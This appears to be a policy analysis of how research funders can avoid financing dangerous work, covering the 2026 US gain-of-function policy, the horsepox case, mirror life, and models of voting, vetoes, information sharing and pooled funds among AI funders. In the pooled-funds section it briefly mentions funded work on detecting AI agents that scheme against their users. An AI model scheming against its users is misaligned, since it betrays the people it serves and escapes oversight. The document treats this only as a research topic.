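The lead researcher must assess a project before applying for money and confirm the result in writing. If the work might fall into either category, the researcher analyses its risks and benefits with an institutional committee, which must have at least five members and no conflicts of interest. A designated official at the institution certifies every application. The funding agency then checks the researchers' statements and looks for dangerous projects they missed.

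A single Independent Third-Party Review Body will assess the flagged proposals for every federal agency. Its members will include specialists in microbiology, medicine, security, law enforcement and ethics, and the government must publish their names. The body should give its advice within 90 days, or 30 for emergencies and urgent national security work. It can also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declared their projects safe. This partly fixes the weakness of the 2017 system, in which reviewers saw only the proposals an agency decided to refer. The body's advice is not binding, and the agency still makes the funding decision.

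After receiving a grant, a researcher whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours. Researchers or institutions that violate the rules, including by failing to recognise and report such work, can lose their current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may treat one scientist's violation as the employer's. Award terms will also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses from a false statement.

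Counting from 20 July 2026, the policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body (until 18 October) and 120 days to issue guidance (until 17 November). It gave institutions 180 days to set up their committees (until 16 January 2027). In early December ASPR had said only that a federally funded research centre would run the review body, and was still promising further details "at a later date". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the paused projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

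### Biology done on a computer

The policy restricts AI much less than laboratory work. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a country or entity of concern is involved. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make or modify the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office will also convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments involving both biology and AI.

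This policy would therefore not stop a federal agency from funding the virology engineers' model. The exemption has some justification, since a computer design cannot infect anyone and the same software may help to develop medicines. But the exemption relies on somebody checking the work before it reaches a laboratory. Once the engineers put their model online, someone with no federal grant and no institution to check their work could use it.

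Monitoring could lead to stricter rules later. For now it gives the group no power over grants, and funders decide whether and how to review AI proposals.

### The administration's reasons and the scientists' objections

The administration argues that taxpayers should not finance research that could endanger them. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said in HHS's announcement that the government was "replacing weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards." NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that funding agencies would no longer assess their own work. He also says that the overwhelming majority of biomedical research brings enormous benefits, and the policy still allows work on vaccines and treatments.

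The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) supports strong oversight but objects to this version. ASM (2026) calls the definitions broad and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous, and notes that the penalties for violations are high. Allen Segal, its chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP that he would prefer investment in safer facilities and training (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

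Lipsitch, who liked the 2024 rules, is less sure about the new ones. He thinks officials could apply them in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the excerpt of the Science report in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, sees the rules as an attempt to frighten scientists away from infectious disease research altogether. She points out that researchers often run experiments because they can't predict the results.

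The paused projects partly support these complaints. Some studied tuberculosis, which scientists do not usually expect to cause an explosive outbreak because it spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics. Others looked at antibodies and did not use a pathogen directly. A vague rule with severe penalties also gives a university good reason to drop a harmless project that sounds dangerous.

Even a clear rule would block some good projects, because the researcher, the institution, the agency and the review body can each stop a proposal. If each independently lets through 90% of good projects and half of harmful ones, 66% of the good ones and 6% of the harmful ones pass all four. Losing about a third of good projects to stop most harmful ones may be well worth it for experiments that could start a pandemic, but not for tuberculosis studies. The review also applies only to people who want federal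 money.

### Horsepox

In 2016 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a relative of smallpox that scientists believed had died out in nature. Tonix, a small American drug company, paid for the work, hoping to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. The project cost roughly $100,000 and took about six months. Evans described it to a World Health Organization committee that November, and the journal PLOS ONE published the study in January 2018.

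Nobody thinks horsepox itself is a serious threat to people, but critics worried that the study showed others how to recreate smallpox, which killed around 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Some also doubted that the world needed another smallpox vaccine. Evans's defenders could answer that experts already knew smallpox could be recreated, and Tonix later developed a candidate vaccine from the horsepox virus. The project's value is still disputed.

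The American reviews of the time could not have stopped the horsepox experiment. Tonix funded it without US government money, so no federal agency had a grant to refuse. The work also took place in Canada, the 2014 pause covered only influenza, SARS and MERS, and horsepox was not among the 15 agents on the university list, so even a federal grant for the same experiment might have escaped special review. There is also no sign that cautious funders had turned the project down before Tonix agreed. The case is therefore good evidence that one private backer can be enough, but it does not show a rejected project moving from one funder to the next.

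The 2026 policy closes some of these gaps. It covers the recreation of extinct agents, and its definition of harm to society includes dangerous information. A federal agency would probably now have to refuse a proposal like Evans's. If Tonix paid a federally funded American university to do the same work, the university would have to identify the project and report it to the government, but the policy would not forbid the work. Reports are due only once a year, so a six-month project could end before the government learned of it.

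One funder's review achieves little alone when many others can pay. In the model with fifteen funders, a project worth −1 still gets funded 91% of the time if one of them always refuses it. The US government's review matters far more than one of those fifteen for expensive research, because few others could pay for years of work in a high-security laboratory, but many could fund a $100,000 project.

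### Conditions on the institution

The government can regulate research funded by companies and foundations by requiring institutions that want federal grants, such as universities, to follow certain rules in all their laboratories. NIH already does this with its safety guidelines for genetic engineering, which cover the whole institution, including experiments NIH doesn't fund. In August, NIH (2026) proposed extending the guidelines to biological hazards more generally, including natural microbes that cause human disease.

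This can be powerful because a university might lose hundreds of millions of dollars in federal grants over one small private project. An independent check at the institution on every funder's grants would work like a strict screen on regrantors' grants. It would cut the chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead from 92.5% to 14.7%, but it would also block 16% of projects worth +1, almost all of which would otherwise be funded.

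Some laboratories take no federal money and so escape this review. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. Some of those companies have federal contracts, so the share that escapes review may be smaller. If a quarter of projects did escape, the average chance of approval for a project worth −1 would be 34%. It would be higher if teams with risky ideas moved to the laboratories without review.

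The 2026 policy contains a partial version of this approach:

| Who pays, and where | What the policy requires |
|---|---|
| The US government, anywhere | No dangerous gain-of-function research; independent review of potential cases |
| Someone else, at an institution with federal life sciences funding | The institution must identify both kinds and report them every year; the policy "strongly" encourages it to prevent and stop the dangerous kind |
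| Someone else, at an institution without such funding | Nothing compulsory, though ignoring the advice may affect future eligibility for federal money |

An institution can lose its federal funding if it fails to report privately funded work, but the ban does not cover that work. Agencies could still go further in their guidance, because the policy tells institutions to adopt procedures for "identifying and addressing" such research in all their laboratories and does not define "addressing".

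The 2025 order seems to have been meant to go further. It told agencies to make every grant recipient certify that it does not "operate, participate in, or fund" dangerous gain-of-function research, though the wording may cover only work abroad. The order remains in force, but the 2026 policy does not include this certification among the three terms it lists for every award. A much stricter Senate bill from February 2025 would cut off all federal research grants to any university or institute that does dangerous gain-of-function work, whoever pays for that work.

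### Rules for everyone

The other approach is a law that covers all research regardless of who pays for it. The United States has one for certain pathogens and toxins, enforced through the Federal Select Agent Program. Anyone who wants to possess, use or transfer a listed agent must register, and the government can fine those who break the rules. In 2023 the programme covered 226 organisations and 8,599 people. Its weakness is that it applies only to listed agents, and the list included smallpox but not horsepox.

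The 2026 policy contains no such rule for gain-of-function research. In a footnote, the government acknowledges that it would need further legislation to stop all such work by American organisations. GAO had already recommended a single federal body to assess the risks of dangerous pathogen research, including privately funded work, but nobody had created one by December 2025. The proposed Risky Research Review Act would give an independent board the final say over dangerous projects, but only those seeking federal money.

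The order of May 2025 was supposed to address this. It gave officials until 1 November 2025 to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research done without federal funding, and to send the president a proposal for legislation where they lacked the legal power. The strategy does not appear to have been published in the thirteen months since that deadline. The July 2026 policy only promises that a working group will "explore" further action, including on private research, which suggests that officials had not settled on a plan almost nine months after the deadline.

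A general law could cover work like the horsepox project if it took place in the United States, but researchers could still move to a country with looser rules. The law would also make the government's mistakes harder to work around. At present, if NIH wrongly pauses a tuberculosis study, a foundation may be able to fund it instead. If a law applied the same vague definition to everyone, no other funder could support the study. A law is therefore safest when it covers a narrow set of clearly dangerous experiments.

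Governments can also regulate the suppliers that laboratories depend on. Evans's team bought its DNA from a commercial company, and a rule requiring such companies to check for dangerous orders would apply to every customer, whoever funds the work. The 2025 order called for this screening to cover research without federal money too. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked Congress to make it compulsory, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*. Screening cannot catch a virology model, however, because its makers can train and publish it without buying any DNA. Until a law covers such projects, their funders decide whether to support them, and some research funders have made voluntary commitments about what they will support.

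## Joint commitments by funders of life science

Life science funders have tried two kinds of voluntary commitment. Some have promised to check proposals for danger, though each funder still makes its own decisions. Others have ruled out one goal, creating mirror-image life, whoever proposes it.

### The Bio Funders Compact

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, launched the Bio Funders Compact in June 2024 with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. Most funders do not review proposals rigorously for safety and security, according to NTI's *International Bio Funders Compact*, and private funders often have few safeguards or none. Signatories promise to:

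1. review proposals for the risk of accidents and misuse before funding them
2. check afterwards that researchers follow good safety and security practices
3. write a plan for keeping the pledge that suits their own organisation
4. put a particular person or team in charge
5. share good practice with other funders.

The Compact also suggests ways to keep these promises, such as reviewing computer-based research whose designs could be harmful if made in a laboratory. A signatory that conducted such reviews would have to assess the virology model, which the US government's 2026 policy exempts.

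NTI's *Risky Business* summarises guidance for these reviews that NTI published in 2025. A funder first spends a few minutes checking whether the proposal involves a microbe known to cause epidemics, a change that could make a microbe more dangerous, or an agent with unknown risks that might harm many people. If not, the proposal goes through the funder's normal process. If it does, the funder asks whether the team can work safely and has minimised the risks, whether the public benefits are substantial and fairly shared, and whether a safer method would achieve the same goal. The funder should reject proposals whose benefits don't justify their risks, and it can attach conditions to the rest, such as limits on publishing sensitive results.

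Two foundations could both follow this guidance and still disagree about whether the virology model's benefits are substantial. The Compact does not oblige either foundation to respect the other's refusal to fund it. NTI mentions sharing records of rejected research only as an example of what signatories might do.

Funders can compare their methods at the Bio Funders Forum, which first met in October 2024. At the second meeting, in May 2025, they discussed how to weigh risks against benefits and what to do about AI tools that design biological molecules. According to NTI's *Biological Research Funders Prioritize Stronger Biosecurity and Biosafety Practices*, they wanted to prevent misuse but also stressed fair access to the tools. These aims can conflict, because the simplest way to give everyone access to a model is to let anyone download it.

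CEPI, the Global Health Security Fund and Sentinel Bio were the Compact's first signatories, and NTI still listed only those three in August 2026. All three work on health security, so even before signing they probably took these risks more seriously than most funders.

Suppose three of the fifteen funders in the earlier model sign a pledge to review proposals, and better reviews halve their errors. The chance that at least one funder approves a project worth −1 falls only from 92.5% to 88%, because the other twelve judge as badly as before. If all fifteen signed and improved equally, it would fall to 29%. Such a pledge can therefore prevent many harmful projects without giving anyone a veto, but only if most of the possible funders join.

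Three British funders had tried something similar in 2005. The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), the Medical Research Council (MRC) and the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, adopted a joint policy on the misuse of research. They added a question about misuse to their application forms, asked outside reviewers to look for it, and gave their funding committees a procedure for handling concerns. Each funder still made its own decisions. The policy's advantage was that it covered the large share of British life science that these three funded.

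### What mirror life is and why it might be dangerous

Many of life's molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. *Mirror life* means organisms built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and estimates of how long it would take range from 10 to 30 years. A mirror bacterium could feed on simple nutrients that have no handedness. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could then spread around the world, killing people, animals and plants, with no way to remove it.

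Some scientists think the fear of mirror bacteria is exaggerated. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, points out in BBC Science Focus' *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that short chains of mirror-image amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also expects several common antibiotics to work on mirror bacteria, but early computer simulations suggest that few would (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Researchers can test parts of this disagreement without making a mirror organism, for example by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules.

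### How funders came to support it and then oppose it

In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund. They chose mirror bacteria. "Everybody—everybody—thought this was cool," the biologist John Glass recalls in Ornes (2026), *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. Ireland reports that the foundation then awarded a team $4 million to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", while Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the figure at $3 million. China's main science foundation funded work on mirror versions of the machinery that copies and reads genes, and the European Commission funded a research group with similar goals.

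The funders all seem to have missed the same danger. None of them was overruling more cautious colleagues, so this was not an example of the unilateralist's curse. Glass remembers no immunologist or infectious disease specialist at the 2019 meeting, so a majority vote there would also have approved the idea. Having only one funder would not have helped either if it had asked the same experts.

An additional funder did help researchers examine the danger. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, began paying Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to study biological risks, including mirror life. In 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, hoping that Relman would find a mistake, but neither Relman nor the ecologists and immunologists he consulted could find one. The group that then investigated the danger included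 Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Glass became convinced too, and told Ornes he had felt ill when he realised where 20 years of his own work might lead.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues published *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* in the journal *Science*. They wrote that most of them had started out sceptical. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed them to be safe, and that funders "make clear that they will not support such work". They wanted research on individual mirror-image molecules to continue, because the body breaks these down slowly, which could make medicines last longer.

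Having more funders can therefore reduce harm when one of them pays for criticism that the others overlooked. But Coefficient Giving also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the nonprofit that now organises much of the discussion. A foundation that hears the same warning from several groups should check whether each group reached that conclusion independently.

### Who has refused, and what they have ruled out

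Renaissance Philanthropy, which sets up and runs science programmes for donors, announced on 18 November 2025 that it would not fund "research towards the creation of mirror organisms". According to Ornes, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation has also said it will not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. This is a narrow exception to Sloan's usual interests, since it runs a programme on the boundary between matter and life that has invited scientists to work on questions including "Can we build a live synthetic cell?"

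Ireland reports that several American funders have made differing commitments on mirror life. Some have refused to fund research that aims to create it. Others have said that the synthetic biology they support should avoid making it possible, which could also rule out research with other aims. The US government became the largest funder to refuse when its July 2026 policy barred federal money for creating mirror organisms.

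In October 2025, UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that now includes BBSRC and MRC, added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, but did not refuse to fund it. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium, which it has no power to impose. In July 2026, BBC Science Focus still described both a moratorium and a ban under the Biological Weapons Convention as proposals. The National University of Singapore planned to host an international meeting on mirror biology in autumn 2026. A separate international group was still preparing its advice to governments in mid-November, according to Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*.

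Without a ban, the refusals work only if most of the funders that could pay take part. *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* (Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman, 2025) calls for as many funders as possible to join, especially the largest, "lest researchers simply find a different, willing funder." High costs make this easier for now. The paper suggests that an effort to create mirror bacteria in less than ten years might take $500 million to $1 billion, which few funders could provide. If only three could pay for a project worth −1, the chance that at least one approved it would be 40%. If two of the three refused on principle, the chance would fall to 16%.

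But a team could raise the money in parts, with different funders each paying a few million dollars for a component that has other uses. The most disputed component is a mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the structure that builds proteins in cells. Adamala would stop there, because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror organism would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell. He thinks mirror ribosomes are worth developing because they might make useful drugs more efficiently than chemistry can. A funder could therefore pay for a mirror ribosome and still keep a promise not to create mirror life. The United Nations' scientific advisers warned in March 2026 that progress on such parts could make mirror life cheaper and so let more people attempt it.

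No funder seems to have had to keep its promise by refusing a determined team with a proposal ready. Cuéllar and colleagues knew of nobody trying to make mirror bacteria in 2025, and several scientists who had once wanted to do so had already changed their minds. The promises may still discourage anyone from starting again.

### Why a narrow refusal was easier to agree on

The funders refusing to fund mirror life are a broader group than those that joined the Compact. The Compact's three signatories are health security funders, whereas the refusing group includes general science funders that might otherwise have supported mirror life. Part of the reason is surely that joining the Compact takes more work, since signatories must assign staff and review proposals for years. Refusing to fund mirror life takes one announcement and, at present, means turning nobody away.

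It also helps that a grant officer can usually tell whether a proposal aims to create a mirror organism, although mirror ribosomes are a harder case. The Compact's signatories, by contrast, have to judge each risky proposal separately, and a funder may hesitate to sign without knowing which projects it will have to give up.

The scientists who issued the warning also expect little benefit from mirror bacteria. The most plausible use is making mirror-image molecules for medicine, which chemists can already make in other ways. The main objection to funders acting together is that a shared mistake leaves a good project with no one to fund it, but funders who refuse this work are unlikely to miss a very good project.

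If the foundations decline to fund mirror bacteria, no company is ready to fund them instead. *Risks of mirror bacteria*, from the J. Craig Venter Institute, where Glass works, describes interest in the bacteria as "currently academic". Companies are interested in individual mirror molecules, however, and those that want to make them more cheaply may resist restrictions on mirror ribosomes.

Some of the people most able to build mirror life are now asking funders not to pay for it. Their change of mind is persuasive because they understand the technology and gave up a project that excited them. It also lets funders refuse without offending the scientists they usually support.

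These explanations come from a single case, so nobody can tell which mattered most. NTI has proposed combining the two approaches by using the Compact and its forum to restrict funding for high-risk mirror biology, which would give the Compact's signatories a specific project to refuse together.

### Which AI projects meet the same conditions

The virology model meets some of these conditions, but a cheaper method of training AI meets very few.

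| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Downloadable virology model | Cheaper training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear boundary | Yes for the organism, disputed for its parts | Fairly clear | No |
| Little expected benefit | Yes, according to most experts | Disputed | No |
| Distant commercial interest | Yes | Yes, if the model is free | No |
| Former proponents among the critics | Yes | A few developers have set limits | Some, but many others still build AI |
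| Few possible funders | Yes, for now | No | No |

Funders could promise not to pay for any downloadable model trained on viruses that infect people. Grant officers could check this from the proposal, and Evo 2's developers have already accepted a similar limit.

Keeping the promise would mean giving up more benefit than refusing to fund mirror life does, because a virology model might speed up vaccine development. Funders could keep much of that benefit more safely by paying only for a version hosted on the developers' own computers, just as chemical synthesis offers a safer way to make mirror-image molecules.

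The low cost of some projects is the greater difficulty, because a $2 million project would still have many possible backers even if most foundations promised not to fund it. A joint refusal would work better if its signatories published their reasons, as the mirror-life scientists did, because a donor who had never considered the danger might then lower their estimate of the project's value.

A cheaper AI training method has both safety and commercial uses, so funders would struggle to agree on what to refuse, and a company would gladly pay for the work if they declined. Some prominent AI researchers now warn about the technology they helped create, including Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, but many of their colleagues disagree. Thousands of people are working on more powerful AI, whereas nobody is known to be building mirror bacteria.

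## Ways for AI funders to coordinate

Funders can decide in advance not to fund mirror life research because almost nobody wants to pay for it. But most AI projects have well-informed supporters as well as opponents, so funders who want to avoid the worst mistakes have to compare opinions on each project. They could vote, share information, pool their money or ask outsiders to review proposals.

### Five rules for five funders

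Suppose five funders consider one project worth −1 and another worth +1. Their errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The chance that each project goes ahead depends on how much agreement the funders require:

| Rule | Project worth −1 | Project worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one yes | 58% | 99.99% |
| Two yeses | 18% | 99.7% |
| A majority | 3% | 97% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |
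| One yes, but any funder with an estimate below −1 can veto | 3% | 89% |

As before, each funder judges either project correctly 84.1% of the time. If one funder's approval is enough, a single mistake gets the harmful project funded, while the good project goes unfunded only if all five underrate it.

Requiring a second funder's approval blocks many harmful projects, because such projects often have only one mistaken supporter. Exactly one funder approves the project worth −1 in 40% of cases, and the rule stops all of these. The rule rarely blocks a good project, because a project worth +1 has only one supporter in 0.3% of cases.

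Under majority rule, at least three of the five funders must make the same mistake to finance a harmful project or reject a good one, and each of these errors happens about 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity reverses the results of the one-yes rule, because a harmful project goes ahead only if all five funders make a mistake, while a single mistake stops a good one.

With the veto, each of the five funders has an even chance of rating the harmful project below −1, so there is a 1 in 32 chance that nobody blocks it. Each funder has only a 2.3% chance of mistakenly rating the good project that low, but with five funders, there is an 11% chance that at least one blocks it.

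The best rule depends on the ratio of good proposals to harmful ones. With harms and benefits of equal size, as here, requiring one funder's approval does more good than requiring two only if the ratio is at least about 150 to one. Requiring two approvals does more good than requiring a majority if the ratio is above about five to one.

The choice of rule matters less when funders tend to make the same errors. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, funders approve the harmful project 41% of the time under the one-yes rule and about 11% of the time under majority rule.

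Bostrom and colleagues also consider actors who share everything they know and act on their best joint estimate. If the five funders averaged their estimates, they would approve the harmful project 1.3% of the time and the good one 98.7%. This beats a majority vote because an average reflects how good or bad each funder thinks a project is. The group could instead let an arbitrary member, such as the tallest, decide for everyone. The harmful project would then go ahead 15.9% of the time however many funders there were, but the group would lose the benefit of everyone else's judgment.

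Their slogan for this kind of deference is "comply in action, defy in thought." A funder that loses a vote accepts the result but doesn't have to change its mind. This matters because majority votes are reliable only while the voters keep thinking for themselves.

### When the most pessimistic funder decides

Giving every funder a veto creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the funder with the lowest estimate of a project's value then decides. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a Norse myth in which the ruler of the underworld promises to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Only one giantess refuses, so Baldr stays dead.

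The reverse curse also gets worse as more funders join. If any funder with an estimate below −1 can veto, a project worth +1 avoids a veto 89% of the time with five funders, 71% with fifteen and 50% with thirty. A veto rule that protects a small group from bad projects could therefore stop a larger group from funding anything unusual.

Funders block far fewer good projects if they reserve the veto for more serious harm. If five funders can each block only projects they rate below −2, 99% of projects worth +1 go ahead. A project worth −1 then has a 27% chance of going ahead, much higher than with the stricter veto but less than half the 58% under the one-yes rule. For a project worth −2, the chance is 0.6%, compared with 11% under the one-yes rule.

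But nobody else can see a funder's estimate. A foundation that merely dislikes a project could say that it fears a disaster, and might even believe it. When the United States vetoed a United Nations resolution on Israeli settlements in 2011, it argued that the resolution would hinder peace talks. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much a veto is based on the stated reason and how much on the vetoing party's own interests.

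In the 2017 online discussion of EA Funds, one person suggested giving each fund manager three vetoes a year, which would encourage them to save vetoes for the worst cases. Another proposed a league of donors who could collectively veto each other's grants. He saw that members might leave when they wanted to make a donation the league had vetoed, and thought a cash deposit might keep them in.

### Private channels for concerns

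Funders can share what they know and still make their own decisions. By 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund and one team at Open Philanthropy had been exchanging information about applicants fairly regularly for about a year, and the fund was working on a wider channel for sharing it.

Funders gain most from sharing facts that are hard to discover. Suppose five funders would each back an applicant unless they found out that he had faked earlier results, and each has a 30% chance of finding out. If they don't talk, he gets money almost every time, because all five would have to discover the fraud separately to stop him. If they share what they find, he gets money only 17% of the time.

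Unfair rumours spread in the same way. Suppose each of five funders has a 3% chance of hearing and believing a false accusation against an honest applicant. If a funder who believes the accusation keeps it private, the applicant can still apply to the others. If funders share accusations and believe each other, 14% of honest applicants lose all five. A private warning can work as an informal veto, without the written reasons or limits that a formal veto might have.

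In 2023, grantmakers and applicants debated what funders should tell each other about the people applying to them. One commenter thought funders should announce plagiarism and faked data publicly but keep opinions to themselves. In this commenter's view, if an acquaintance of one grantmaker thinks an applicant's work lacks rigour, other funders should find their own experts. Another commenter did not want funders telling each other things they wouldn't tell the applicant. But a funder may have promised confidentiality to someone who complained about harassment, and telling the accused person could reveal who complained.

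Data protection law also limits these exchanges. In Europe, applicants can generally ask to see what a funder has written about them, and the funder needs a lawful reason to share it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants mainly on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, deals with this by asking applicants what it can share. It may show an application to other funders who might support the project, but otherwise it keeps its evaluations private unless the applicant agrees.

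Such a policy protects applicants, but under it proposals reach potential supporters more easily than warnings do. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) also helps other donors by listing organisations that could use more money. This benefits good projects, but if a harmful one gets onto such a list, more donors will consider it without seeing the doubts of those who left it off their own lists.

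Grant officers also have little to gain from writing a warning. If they are right, nobody may ever know, and if the applicant hears about the warning, they have made an enemy. Details of dangerous research can be hazardous to share. A foundation that explained exactly how someone could misuse the virology model would be giving instructions to the other fourteen funders and anyone the message leaked to. It could instead say that a biosecurity specialist had found a serious problem, and offer to put the other funders in touch with the specialist.

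Even accurate information can do harm if funders use it in place of their own judgment. If four funders copy the first one's opinion, all five decisions rest on one judgment, and a project worth −1 goes ahead 15.9% of the time, compared with 3% when a majority of five independent judgments decides. Funders can reduce copying by recording their own estimates before they read anyone else's.

### Asking about earlier refusals

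An easier method is to ask applicants where else they have applied and what happened. This works even for donors who aren't in any private channel, such as an Anthropic employee making a first large grant, and it lets applicants give their side. One applicant said he told a funder which parts of an earlier rejection he agreed with and which he didn't.

Applicants have a reason to leave things out when asked about earlier applications. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) similarly notes that applicants gain little by volunteering the possible harms of their research, because funders' criteria mostly stress benefits. When a British research council asked nanoscience applicants for a register of risks, most listed fairly minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Answers about earlier applications are easier to check, since the new funder can ask the old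 one. The new funder could also make a false answer grounds for ending the grant.

Asking applicants about past refusals is hardest on unconventional teams, which are refused more often even when their ideas are good. Many funders never explain their refusals, so a team may be able to report only that it was turned down. A new funder should therefore ignore refusals made because the earlier funder had no money left or funds a different subject, and follow up on any that might concern safety or honesty.

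### Credit registers and export refusals

Lenders have a more systematic way to find out about each other's applicants. In the United States, private credit bureaus collect records of people's debts and missed payments. When someone applies for a loan, the lender's check usually stays on their record for two years. Other lenders can see that the person applied, but not whether the loan was approved. A lender that refuses someone because of a credit report has to tell them, and they can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Most negative entries disappear after seven years.

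AI funders could copy parts of this. A register might show that the virology engineers had applied to fourteen foundations, without showing what any foundation decided. Each foundation could add a note asking others to contact it about safety. Applicants could see and correct their own entries, and old entries would expire.

A funders' register would hold less reliable information than a credit bureau, though, because a bank can prove that a borrower missed a payment, while most concerns about a grant are opinions. Private donors also couldn't be made to consult the register, whereas a credit bureau covers so many lenders that few borrowers can avoid it. And showing how many times a team had applied could put donors off a good team that had simply been persistent.

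The Australia Group, formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, has more than 40 member governments that coordinate export controls on materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A member that refuses an export for this reason notifies the others. If another member receives a request for essentially the same export, it must consult the member that refused before approving it, but it can still approve the export afterwards.

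The equivalent for funders would be a promise that, before paying for a project, they will speak to anyone who has refused it as dangerous. Suppose there are two funders, and whenever they disagree they talk and act on the average of their estimates. The chance that a project worth −1 goes ahead then falls from 29% to 8%, while the chance for a project worth +1 falls from 97.5% to 92%. Real conversations will achieve less, because a funder who favors a project won't always move halfway toward the other's estimate.

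Consulting a funder that has refused a project on safety grounds takes a phone call and perhaps a few days, and other projects wouldn't need it. Applicants might avoid the check by changing the project's title or splitting the work in two, so funders would have to agree on what counts as the same project. Funders outside the group could also ignore the rule, just as suppliers in China and Russia can ignore the Australia Group's export rules because their countries aren't members. Many new donors would not belong to a funders' version.

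### Pooled funds

Funders who pay into a *pooled fund* let one team choose the grants. The AI Safety Fund began in late 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Jaan Tallinn and several foundations. In one round, the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The projects included work on detecting AI agents that scheme against their users and on testing whether AI could help with biological attacks.

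Pooling money lets applicants submit one proposal instead of writing to every contributor, and lets small funders share expert reviewers. But it reduces the number of possible backers only if the contributors stop making similar grants themselves. If five funders set up a joint fund and keep making their own grants, a harmful project has six chances of approval. For a project worth −1, this raises the probability of funding from 58% to 65% if the fund's staff make independent errors. The AI Safety Fund's $10 million is less than 1% of what donors will give to AI safety nonprofits this year, so its contributors have plenty left to spend separately.

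A pool also makes grantees depend on whoever runs it. The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the AI Safety Fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by the four AI companies, then took over. The companies have useful technical knowledge, but their own organisation now manages money meant partly for independent tests of their products. METR could hardly apply to the fund, because it takes no money from AI companies.

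### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to combine several people's opinions without forcing them to agree. Its 2025 round recommended $34.33 million for 89 organisations, and 86% of the money went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, each rated how valuable an extra dollar would be to each applicant at different levels of funding. They discussed their ratings and could revise them. Tallinn then decided how much money each recommender would control. A computer program cycled through the recommenders, giving $1,000 at a time to whichever applicant the current recommender valued most, until the money ran out.

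An applicant can therefore succeed with one strong supporter. The fund says in *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) that its system generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about. For instance, the research group PIBBSS got a recommendation for $1,014,000, of which $1,002,000 came from a panel of three people.

The fund also adds an artificial recommender whose ratings are the average of everyone else's. This recommender allocated nothing to PIBBSS. But it controlled only $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total, so it could reward projects with broad support but could not stop a single enthusiastic recommender from funding a project without it.

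Recommenders who object to a grant can put their disagreement on record. At least two of them publicly disowned the recommendation of $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, but it stood anyway. Their dissent doesn't mean the grant was harmful, since the company also had supporters on the panel. Public dissent is an easy way to warn later funders, and it does the applicant much less harm than a veto would.

Because a full round takes six to eight months, the fund also lets trusted individuals make *speculation grants*, which usually arrive within a month of approval. This is close to a pure one-approval rule. In 2025 one organisation, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, had already received $235,000 when the recommenders decided that $85,000 was about right. The fund didn't ask for the difference back. However, people who make speculation grants get more money to give if the recommenders later rate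 their choices highly, so they have a reason to consider what others will think. The FTX Foundation's regrantors, by contrast, earned more by making more grants.

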